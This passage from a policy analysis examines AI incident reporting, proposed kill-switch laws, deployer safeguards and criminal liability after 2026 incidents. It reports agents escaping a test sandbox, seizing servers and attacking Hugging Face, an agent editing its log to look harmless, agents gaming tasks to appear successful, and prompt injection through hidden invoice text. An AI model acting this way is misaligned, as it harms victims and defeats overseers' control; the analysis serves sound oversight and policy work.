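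The comparison with aviation is limited because a frontier developer is a large company that may profit from taking risks, unlike an individual pilot who could lose a licence. Full immunity could let a company escape punishment for careless testing by filing a form. A better rule would copy aviation's exception for accidents. OpenAI could then have safely reported in June that agents had taken control of its package server, but it would have had no protection for the July attack on Hugging Face. A June report would have been especially valuable because there was still time to fix the sandbox.

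### Investigations by state attorneys general

Because there is no clear duty to report incidents, state officials have used their general investigative powers to get information from OpenAI. On 4 August 2026, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company, criticising it for failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report wrongdoing, and to stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter could not compel an answer, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

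California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can demand far more than the four items in an incident report, including internal documents. But the states rely on consumer protection laws, which legislators wrote to catch companies that cheat their customers. The MIT Technology Review article says these laws are not designed for thorough investigations of AI security incidents.

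Bonta's experience supports that view. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes the company's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 or more cases in which the company lost control of agents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and notified the organisations affected. No court has tested the state's allegations.

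Investigations of this kind also begin late. The states wrote to OpenAI only after it had announced its part in the attack, and a subpoena is of little use when no official has heard of the incident. Bonta and more than 20 other attorneys general have called on Congress to regulate large AI models urgently, according to ITWeb.

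## Government power to slow or shut down an AI system

Two pending federal bills would let officials order a developer to restrict or shut down a dangerous AI system. In June 2026, without such a law, the US government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. An emergency order works best against a long attack by agents that depend on a company's own servers. It can do little about copies on other machines or an intrusion that ends before anyone notices.

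### The powers in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to large commercial AI companies. Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules. Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs;
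- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the government identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any government order to slow or shut down its AI system, and that officials would have no direct access to its servers.

The agency would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses. The mildest is throttling, such as by running the model more slowly, admitting fewer users or giving it less computing power. Stronger steps include disabling one ability, such as writing attack code, or suspending the whole system. A company could also move a customer such as a hospital to a backup or an earlier model. The agency would not have to adopt this approach, and if its rules left out throttling, a company might be able to turn a model off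 but not slow it down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto it. Some covered incidents, such as loss of control, require no deaths or losses, so the government could act before any damage occurred, but not solely because a test showed that a model was dangerous. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

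After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The congressional text sets no expiry date for an order.

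A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If its model brought in $60 million a day, paying the penalty would cost less than shutting the model down, so the bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene.

As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

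### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act and EU law

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
| What an order can restrict | A covered company's AI systems | Development, release and internal use of a frontier model | A model's availability on the EU market |
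| Duration | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit |
| Court review | Federal appeals court | Federal district court, but only after a final order | EU courts |
| Maximum fine | $20 million a day | $10 million a day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. According to the July text on Rep. Trahan's website, the developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to show its evidence and prove that it was adequate.

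A final order would require written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The developer could then sue, but the court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could lose a model for 45 days without ordinary court review.

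The bill would make it hard for a developer to evade an order by renaming or slightly changing a model. An order would also cover modified versions and any later model trained largely on the original's outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before making such a request, it can discuss the problem with the developer and make any promised remedies binding. This process suits a persistent defect better than an attack that spreads within hours.

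### Whether the Kill Switch Act would have covered the Hugging Face attack

The posted draft of the bill by Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that this was before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and before OpenAI admitted its models' role on 21 July. That may explain why the bill's wording fits the attack so badly. Lieu and Moran still cited the attack when they announced the bill, and Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) called the bill a direct response to such incidents.

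Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two gaps in the bill. It covers systems that companies offer to third parties, but one of the models in the attack was unreleased. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test.

The third-party condition is probably the smaller obstacle. To be covered, a company must offer "such technology" to others and have earned enough from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" meant one specific model, even GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt, because it went on sale in July 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025. That reading would exempt every new model until at least the following January, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. If the phrase means a company's AI technology in general, the bill would cover OpenAI because of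 its commercial products, and would probably cover its unreleased models too.

The testing exclusion is harder to overcome. The attack may not count as red-teaming, because it left the controlled environment, but the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it or requiring a controlled environment. ExploitGym is structured testing in the ordinary sense because it has fixed tasks and an automatic scorer. OpenAI would therefore have had a strong argument that the attack was exempt.

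In May, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission during a training run. If training does not count as testing, the exclusion could also have meant that the bill covered that incident but not the far more serious attack in July.

Congress could fix this by adding a sentence such as "The testing exclusion does not apply when a system enters a computer without its owner's authorization." The exclusion would then cover simulated break-ins but not attacks on real companies. The new sentence should apply even when the system has not escaped a sandbox, because in the Irregular tests a configuration error had left the internet connection open. The bill should also state that it covers models a company is training, testing or using internally.

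### What a shutdown can stop

Even a better-worded order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's own security team and agents detected and stopped the activity. The two companies connected their investigations only a week later, after OpenAI had begun stopping the tests. An order at that point could still have helped the government preserve evidence and check that the tests had ended.

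For an attack that proceeds at a steady pace, the share of the damage that an order can prevent is roughly:

1 − d/T

Here d is the time before the order takes effect, and T is how long the attack would otherwise last. If it takes three days to detect an attack, identify the model and shut it down, an order could prevent 90% of the damage from a 30-day ransom campaign, but only 25% from a four-day attack and none from a two-day attack. The Kill Switch bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, so officials who relied on those reports could learn of even fairly long attacks only after they had ended.

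A shutdown is most effective when the model runs on its developer's servers. An agent needs a new output from the model to choose each step, so it cannot continue once the model stops running. But any malicious software it has already installed can keep running, and a shutdown cannot recover stolen files.

If an agent has copied its weights to other machines, the developer cannot switch off the copies. Officials would have to find those machines and get their owners or hosting companies to disconnect them. A Kill Switch order would bind only the covered company. A FRONTIER order would also bind people who knew of it and acted with the developer, but probably not someone running a copy independently.

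Open-weight models present the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of users may already have the model by the time its developer takes down the download page. Foreign operators are also hard to reach, because a company with no staff, assets or customers in the United States can ignore an American fine. The Kill Switch bill would allow investigations abroad, but only as far as other laws permit.

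The duty to maintain an off switch may be more valuable than the government's power to order its use, because a company's staff can act within minutes. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. An off switch that depends on machines the agents control could fail. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, but the detailed standards for shutdown would be voluntary, and the text does not mention regular drills.

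### The June shutdown of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the ban was the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

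The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could also write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but other researchers can check its claim by running the same tests.

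The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government's pressure therefore led Anthropic to change its safeguards, but it also left all Fable users without access for nearly three weeks.

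Lieu's office said the Kill Switch bill also addressed the problems behind this episode, and called the use of export law awkward. But researchers bypassing a safeguard would not count as a covered incident unless something worse followed, so the bill probably would not have authorised the June order. The FRONTIER Act would have required the government to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult if older models could do the same thing.

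### Mistakes, political misuse and the cost to defenders

The strongest reason to create a shutdown power is that a company may be too slow or unwilling to act. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June, and a company competing with others has reasons to hope that a warning is false. A statute would also settle who can order a slowdown or shutdown, so officials would not have to search for a suitable law during an emergency.

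Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He is right about short attacks, but his argument is weaker for a campaign that lasts weeks. Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires. Companies could still compete to exceed the bill's minimum standard, which is only the ability to turn a system off.

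The June order shows how a mistake could hurt defenders. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos to find and repair software flaws, and the shutdown interrupted that work while criminals could still use other models. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter saying that defenders had a limited time to use AI to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A long shutdown would use up some of that time. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting the Secretary limit an order to particular users or purposes, which could exempt verified security teams.

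Political misuse is also a serious concern. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no proof that this dispute led to the June order. But a government in conflict with a company should have to explain why it is shutting down that company's product.

The Kill Switch bill offers weak protection against such misuse. Its broad definition of loss of control could cover many ordinary malfunctions. It would require the Secretary to report an order to Congress but sets no deadline. The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards, including written findings, expiry dates and a duty to notify Congress within three days. A good compromise would keep these safeguards but let the government act, as the Kill Switch bill does, on a loss of control that has not yet threatened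 a catastrophe. It should also allow a court to review a provisional order within days.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

Officials can also ask, rather than order, a company to stop. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted such work limited to small, tightly defined teams coordinating closely with it. A senior British cybersecurity official confirmed a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

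The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and were consulting it about what to disclose. They also supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption without these weaknesses, and planned to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027.

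The statement did not announce a pause, and it argued that "slowing legitimate research" would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interpreted the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about the reported request.

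The companies' argument is strong if rivals are close behind, because defenders need time to replace weak encryption. It is weaker if the American models are well ahead, because a pause could delay the discovery of attacks that others might steal or leak. Outsiders cannot judge which is true without knowing what the companies found.

A government request to withdraw an AI model is quick and can keep a dangerous discovery secret, and the company can refuse if it thinks officials are wrong. But officials don't have to give written reasons, set an expiry date or go through court review, and the public may never hear of the request. The company may also feel pressure to comply. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bove also notes that the company relied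 heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, both of which gave it reasons to avoid a conflict.

Neither bill would clearly govern a request like the NSA's. Finding a mathematical weakness is not a covered incident under the Kill Switch bill. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the NSA could say the risk was serious but not imminent. The act would make other restrictions unenforceable, but that would not help a company that complied with a request because it feared losing a government contract.

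## Rules for organisations that deploy agents

An emergency order to stop a model goes to its developer, but the business that uses an agent decides which passwords and tools it gets, and can often stop it sooner. The EU AI Act calls such a business a deployer. A deployer can limit the damage an agent does, mostly through ordinary security measures, even if it cannot predict the agent's behaviour. Few laws yet require those measures specifically for agents. Several governments published advice in 2026, but most of it is voluntary, and the EU's main duties for deployers do not begin until December 2027.

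### Five limits on a purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to read suppliers' e-mails, compare prices, order materials and pay invoices. A criminal sends an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a new bank account and forward the company's customer list. This attack, known as prompt injection, can work because a language model cannot reliably separate the data it reads from the instructions it should follow. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which hidden instructions on a website got Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to steal users' credentials and code.

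**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The purchasing agent needs to read invoices but not the customer list. It can pay suppliers on an approved list, but only an employee can add a new account. The payment system should enforce these limits, so that the attack fails even if the agent treats the invoice as genuine. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes such structural controls from controls in the prompt. A prompt that tells the agent never to pay new accounts is weaker, because the model can misread it or follow a later instruction instead.

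The company could also divide the work between two agents. One would read e-mails but be unable to make payments, and the other would make payments but see only a supplier number and an amount. This avoids what Simon Willison has called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to outside content and the ability to send information out. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, uses his warning to explain why a trusted assistant can become dangerous without any break-in.

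**Human approval** is most useful for irreversible actions, such as a large payment. If the furniture maker requires approval only above $2,000, a misled agent could still place 40 orders of $1,900 each, or $76,000 in total, so the company also needs a daily limit. If the company required approval for everything, checking 600 requests a day at 30 seconds each would take five hours, and a tired employee would soon start clicking "approve" without reading. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A manager who approves hundreds of requests in a row within two seconds each is probably not checking them.

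A second AI agent can help check an agent's work, but it can fail too. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version, with newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

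**Activity logs** record what the agent read, which tools it used and who approved each step. After the false invoice, a log would show which message misled the agent and what it did next. The log has to record actions, because a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. The agent should not be able to edit the log, because an agent in AISI's tests altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Logs prevent harm only if a person or a program reads them in time to act.

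**An agent identifier** is an account or digital credential that belongs to the agent alone. If the agent borrows an employee's login, the company can't tell from the log which of them placed an order, and it can't lock out one without the other. Suppliers that can verify the identifier also know whom to call about a strange order. Agents are hard to trace without this link to a responsible person. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people soon controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. A database error at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords, so owners must be able to cancel and replace an agent's credentials quickly.

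Organisations should have **a way to halt the agent** that also cancels its credentials and any queued payments, and stops any other agents it has started. The controls must be somewhere the agent cannot reach. Halting does not undo finished actions. For example, a supplier that has already cut timber to order will still expect payment. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to.

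Together, a spending limit and a halt put a ceiling on the financial loss:

maximum loss = daily limit × days before the halt

If an agent has a limit of $10,000 a day and someone notices a problem within three days, it can lose at most $30,000, however it behaves. The harm from a stolen customer list can't be capped this way, because nobody can recall the copies. Restricting access to data therefore matters more than being able to stop the agent later.

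### How existing law applies

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate developers, so a furniture maker that deploys an agent has no duties under them. It still has to obey the general laws that govern its business, and it may face lawsuits if the agent harms someone.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for that use. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an agent is itself such a decision, so the company cannot blame the agent for what follows. After the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence. In practice, regulators often enforce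 strict duties more leniently against companies that followed official guidance.

The EU AI Act sets specific duties for deployers, but only for those that use "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, these deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, check the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep logs. They must also suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

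Even then, the purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk. The category covers certain regulated products and eight areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice, but not buying timber. If the furniture maker instead used the agent to rank job applicants, the agent would become high-risk. The furniture maker could then have the much heavier duties of a supplier, because it had changed the system's purpose.

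### Three problems with the EU AI Act

The purchasing agent illustrates Gardhouse and colleagues' broader criticism that the act regulates AI mainly as a technical product, although much of an agent's risk comes from how it is used. Suppose two furniture makers buy the same agent. One lets it read a catalogue, and the other gives it an administrator's password and control of the bank account. The second agent could do far more damage, but the act would put both in the same risk category because they have the same purpose. A better rule would base a deployer's duties on the agent's permissions, such as the power to move money or change other computers.

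The act also splits responsibility among many parties. One company trains the model, another builds the purchasing agent, a third runs the payment tool, and the furniture maker sets the permissions. Companies that make tools for agents often fall outside the act's main categories, even though agents can do little harm without tools.

Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put the suppliers' oversight measures into practice. A regulator could rely on deployers' duty to follow the supplier's instructions, which might include approval steps, but only if those instructions are specific. An explicit duty to use the oversight measures would be safer.

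The third problem is that authorities lack the staff to monitor agents after deployment. The European Commission's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, most of whom had other work to do. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice recommended 200 people to implement the act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. Senior technical staff at the office earn between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AISI. National authorities, which will supervise most deployers, are competing for the same specialists.

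More staff would not fully solve this problem, because suppliers do most of their reporting before a system goes on the market. Officials cannot learn from those reports that a customer later gave the agent an administrator's password.

### Assessing risk when behaviour is unpredictable

Companies usually manage the risks of new technology by identifying what could go wrong, adding safeguards, monitoring for failures and correcting them. Reed and colleagues argue that agents make every step harder. Ordinary purchasing software follows fixed rules, so its owner can list the ways it might fail. An agent chooses its own methods and may change them as it gathers information. It may also take more risks than its owner would, for example by paying an unknown supplier in advance to get a discount.

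Investigating a failure may not reveal much either. If the agent orders ten times too much glue, the same request might produce a correct order the next day.

Some risks are invisible to any single company. Reed and colleagues worry that financial firms' agents, built on similar models and data, could all make the same trades at once. Similarly, hundreds of furniture makers' agents could read one false report of a timber shortage and all rush to buy.

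The paper's most useful advice is to set technical limits on what an agent can do instead of relying on reviews of its decisions afterwards. An organisation can then consider the worst use of each permission, which is easier than predicting what the agent will do. This approach misses harmful combinations of permissions that look safe separately, so testing is still necessary.

Regulators would also need a standard for judging agents. Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This standard is workable for a single order, since an experienced buyer can judge whether it was sensible. It works less well for an agent that places thousands of orders an hour, because a mistake that would be minor if an employee made it could recur thousands of times before anyone noticed.

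As with incident reporting, the law can discourage companies from monitoring their agents closely, because doing so creates evidence against them. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep a minimum set of logs and by allowing leniency for those that act promptly on warnings.

### Official guidance in 2026

Singapore announced its framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's press release, calls it the first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks in advance, make people accountable, use technical controls and tell users what an agent can do. It reserves human approval for important steps because people can't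 continuously watch every agent. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The cybersecurity agencies are more cautious. On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released joint guidance with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), has separate sections on risks from excessive privileges, poor configuration, unexpected behaviour, links between systems and unclear accountability. In its summary, the directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Following that advice, the furniture maker might let its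 agent compare prices for several months before allowing it to pay anyone.

According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and Executive Order 14409 told it to use that power to protect federal systems. But CISA published the advice on AI agents as guidance, which no company has to follow. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has separate criteria for government agencies, including real-time monitoring and a way for people to intervene before an agent takes an irreversible action.

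In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite other NIST work showing that agents with flexible tools can exploit loopholes and appear to succeed. A deployer should therefore not rely on an agent's own report that it has finished a task properly. Neither piece of research imposes duties on deployers.

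Binding rules for UK financial firms already apply indirectly to AI agents. Senior managers can be personally responsible for failures in their area. When a firm outsources important work, it must make sure the supplier discloses serious problems and gives auditors and the regulator access to data. A bank that rents an AI purchasing agent might therefore have a right to information that a furniture maker would have to negotiate for.

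The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said that regulators and consumers need to know what an agent did, on what authority and with what result. It recommended that the FCA develop its own AI agents to supervise firms. A parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must carry out yearly self-assessments and emergency exercises. Reed and colleagues wrote in July that they expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year.

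| Source | Main advice or duty for deployers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Limited access, approval at important steps, testing and monitoring | No |
| Joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies | Low-risk tasks, strict privileges, identity management and oversight | No |
| NIST research | Evidence on monitoring and on how agents exploit loopholes | No |
| Existing UK financial rules | Personal responsibility of managers; conditions for outsourcing | Yes, for regulated firms |
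| Mills Review | Records of agents' actions; supervision with AI | No, a proposal |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Oversight, monitoring, logs and suspension | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |

The break-ins of 2026 did not immediately change this position in Britain. The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* reported in August that a regulator was monitoring developments but had not proposed new rules.

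### Real-time monitoring and shared alerts

Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to supervise agents while they run, because approval before sale is a poor guide to how an agent will behave once it has new data and tools. They cite a bug, which Microsoft confirmed in February 2026, that let its Copilot assistant summarise confidential e-mails for weeks despite company settings meant to prevent this. Monitoring could have revealed that the assistant was ignoring those settings, even if a check before purchase had found them in place.

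Proposed rules include limits on what agents may do, logs, incident reports and the power to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. Agents in critical sectors would have to meet minimum security requirements. The proposals also include shared channels for reporting unusual behaviour, with the EU's cybersecurity agency coordinating national response teams. Small hospitals and utilities would need extra help, since many could not afford to watch an agent around the clock.

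Covino and colleagues make similar proposals for the United States in a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They recommend a common format for security alerts about agents and an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange", through which the major model and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents. If the furniture maker caught the false invoice, it could send out an alert with the hidden text and the criminal's account number. Other companies' software could read the alert and block the same invoice within minutes.

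Sharing also carries risks. A false alert could cut off an honest supplier, so companies would need a quick way to challenge one. Logs may contain trade secrets or personal data, which senders would have to remove. The Congressional Research Service warns that the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 could itself attract attackers, because it would hold sensitive threat data in one place. It adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027.

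Covino and colleagues also call for persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. A water company could then refuse commands from unknown agents and trace a known one to its operator. Limiting the requirement to critical infrastructure is sensible, because requiring agents to identify themselves on every website would make it easy to track what people do through them. But an identifier shows only who runs an agent, and the furniture maker's agent would still have valid credentials if a criminal hijacked it.

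### Criminals who ignore the rules

Criminals will not register their agents, keep accurate logs or ask for approval, but deployment rules can still make their attacks less profitable by protecting potential victims. Least privilege limits what an intruder can reach with one stolen password, and it leaves fewer powerful agents for criminals to hijack.

Agent identifiers help only if a system also checks its human users. If a website doesn't require a login, a criminal's agent can pose as a person using a browser. A bank that requires strong proof of identity from both people and agents is much harder to fool.

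Criminals also depend on other businesses. Csernatoni and Pawlak propose cutting off hostile users' access to models, cloud computing, hosting and payment services. This can work even against some users of open models. APT28, a Russian state-backed hacking group, used a data-stealing tool that sent requests to an open model through Hugging Face, which could have blocked the group. Cut-offs would affect a group less if it ran a model on its own computers, though it may still need hosting and a way to collect ransoms. Authorities would need clear legal powers and an appeal process, because a mistaken cut-off could close an innocent business.

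### Agents in a developer's own tests

A developer that tests an agent also gives it tools and access, so the five limits apply to tests too, with one change. A hacking test has to let the agent attack something, and requiring a human to approve every command would make the test slow and unrealistic. The developer can instead let the agent act freely inside the test network and strictly control everything that crosses the network's boundary.

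Better monitoring might have shortened the 2026 incidents, but OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. Monitoring rules should therefore also specify which alerts require staff to stop a test.

Most deployment rules do not cover these tests. The EU AI Act generally excludes testing before a system goes on the market, and its Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems. The joint guidance addresses organisations that develop agents, but it is voluntary. Covino and colleagues recommend clarifying that Executive Order 14409 applies as soon as a developer starts using a model internally. They also want a common standard for reporting the risks of internal models, though participation in the order's scheme would still be voluntary.

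Legislators could close this gap by placing the duties on whoever runs an agent with access to dangerous tools or other people's systems. This rule would cover a furniture maker, a frontier developer and an outside evaluator such as Irregular, even if the model was never sold.

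## Criminal law, liability and insurance

Few laws yet specify how companies must contain an agent, but a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $4 million in expected harm each year, so a company liable for the full loss would save money by installing it. If victims recovered only a quarter of their losses on average, the company's expected saving would fall to $1 million, less than the system costs. In the United States, victims could find it hard to recover even a quarter of their losses if an agent broke into their systems without anyone ordering it to.

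### Whose intent counts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, a first offence normally carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000. The act defines "person" to include companies.

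The Hugging Face attack had every element of this crime except, arguably, intent. The agents used stolen credentials and copied private data, but nobody at OpenAI told them to. A company's intent is normally judged by the intent of the people who work for it. Some commentators would count the model's own purpose instead. The software developer Laurie Voss objects in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026) that this would in effect make the agent a legal person.

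In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think prosecutors could argue that OpenAI was reckless. They suggest that a provision on recklessly causing damage could cover a company that turns off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the internet. But the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness about the access itself is not enough.

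Their two precedents do not solve this problem, because both defendants intended the act that caused the damage, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay in the sandbox. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student who meant his self-copying program to enter other people's computers, although it spread across thousands of them and did more damage than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker chose to send a remote software update, which caused unintended damage to a vehicle.

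Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that this could matter if a company gives a powerful agent a vague goal and avoids finding out how the agent achieves it. The firm considers a prosecution much harder when neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated the break-in, but adds that ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change that. A prosecutor's best fact is probably that OpenAI's staff resumed testing in July after finding that agents had taken over the package server. This shows that staff accepted a risk of another escape, but not that they wanted one or avoided learning about it.

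In AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo doubted that a criminal case would succeed. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway.

Prosecutors may also find it easier to charge an individual than a company. After an Uber test car killed pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Voss recounts that prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. When an agent works without supervision, there is no equivalent of the safety driver to charge.

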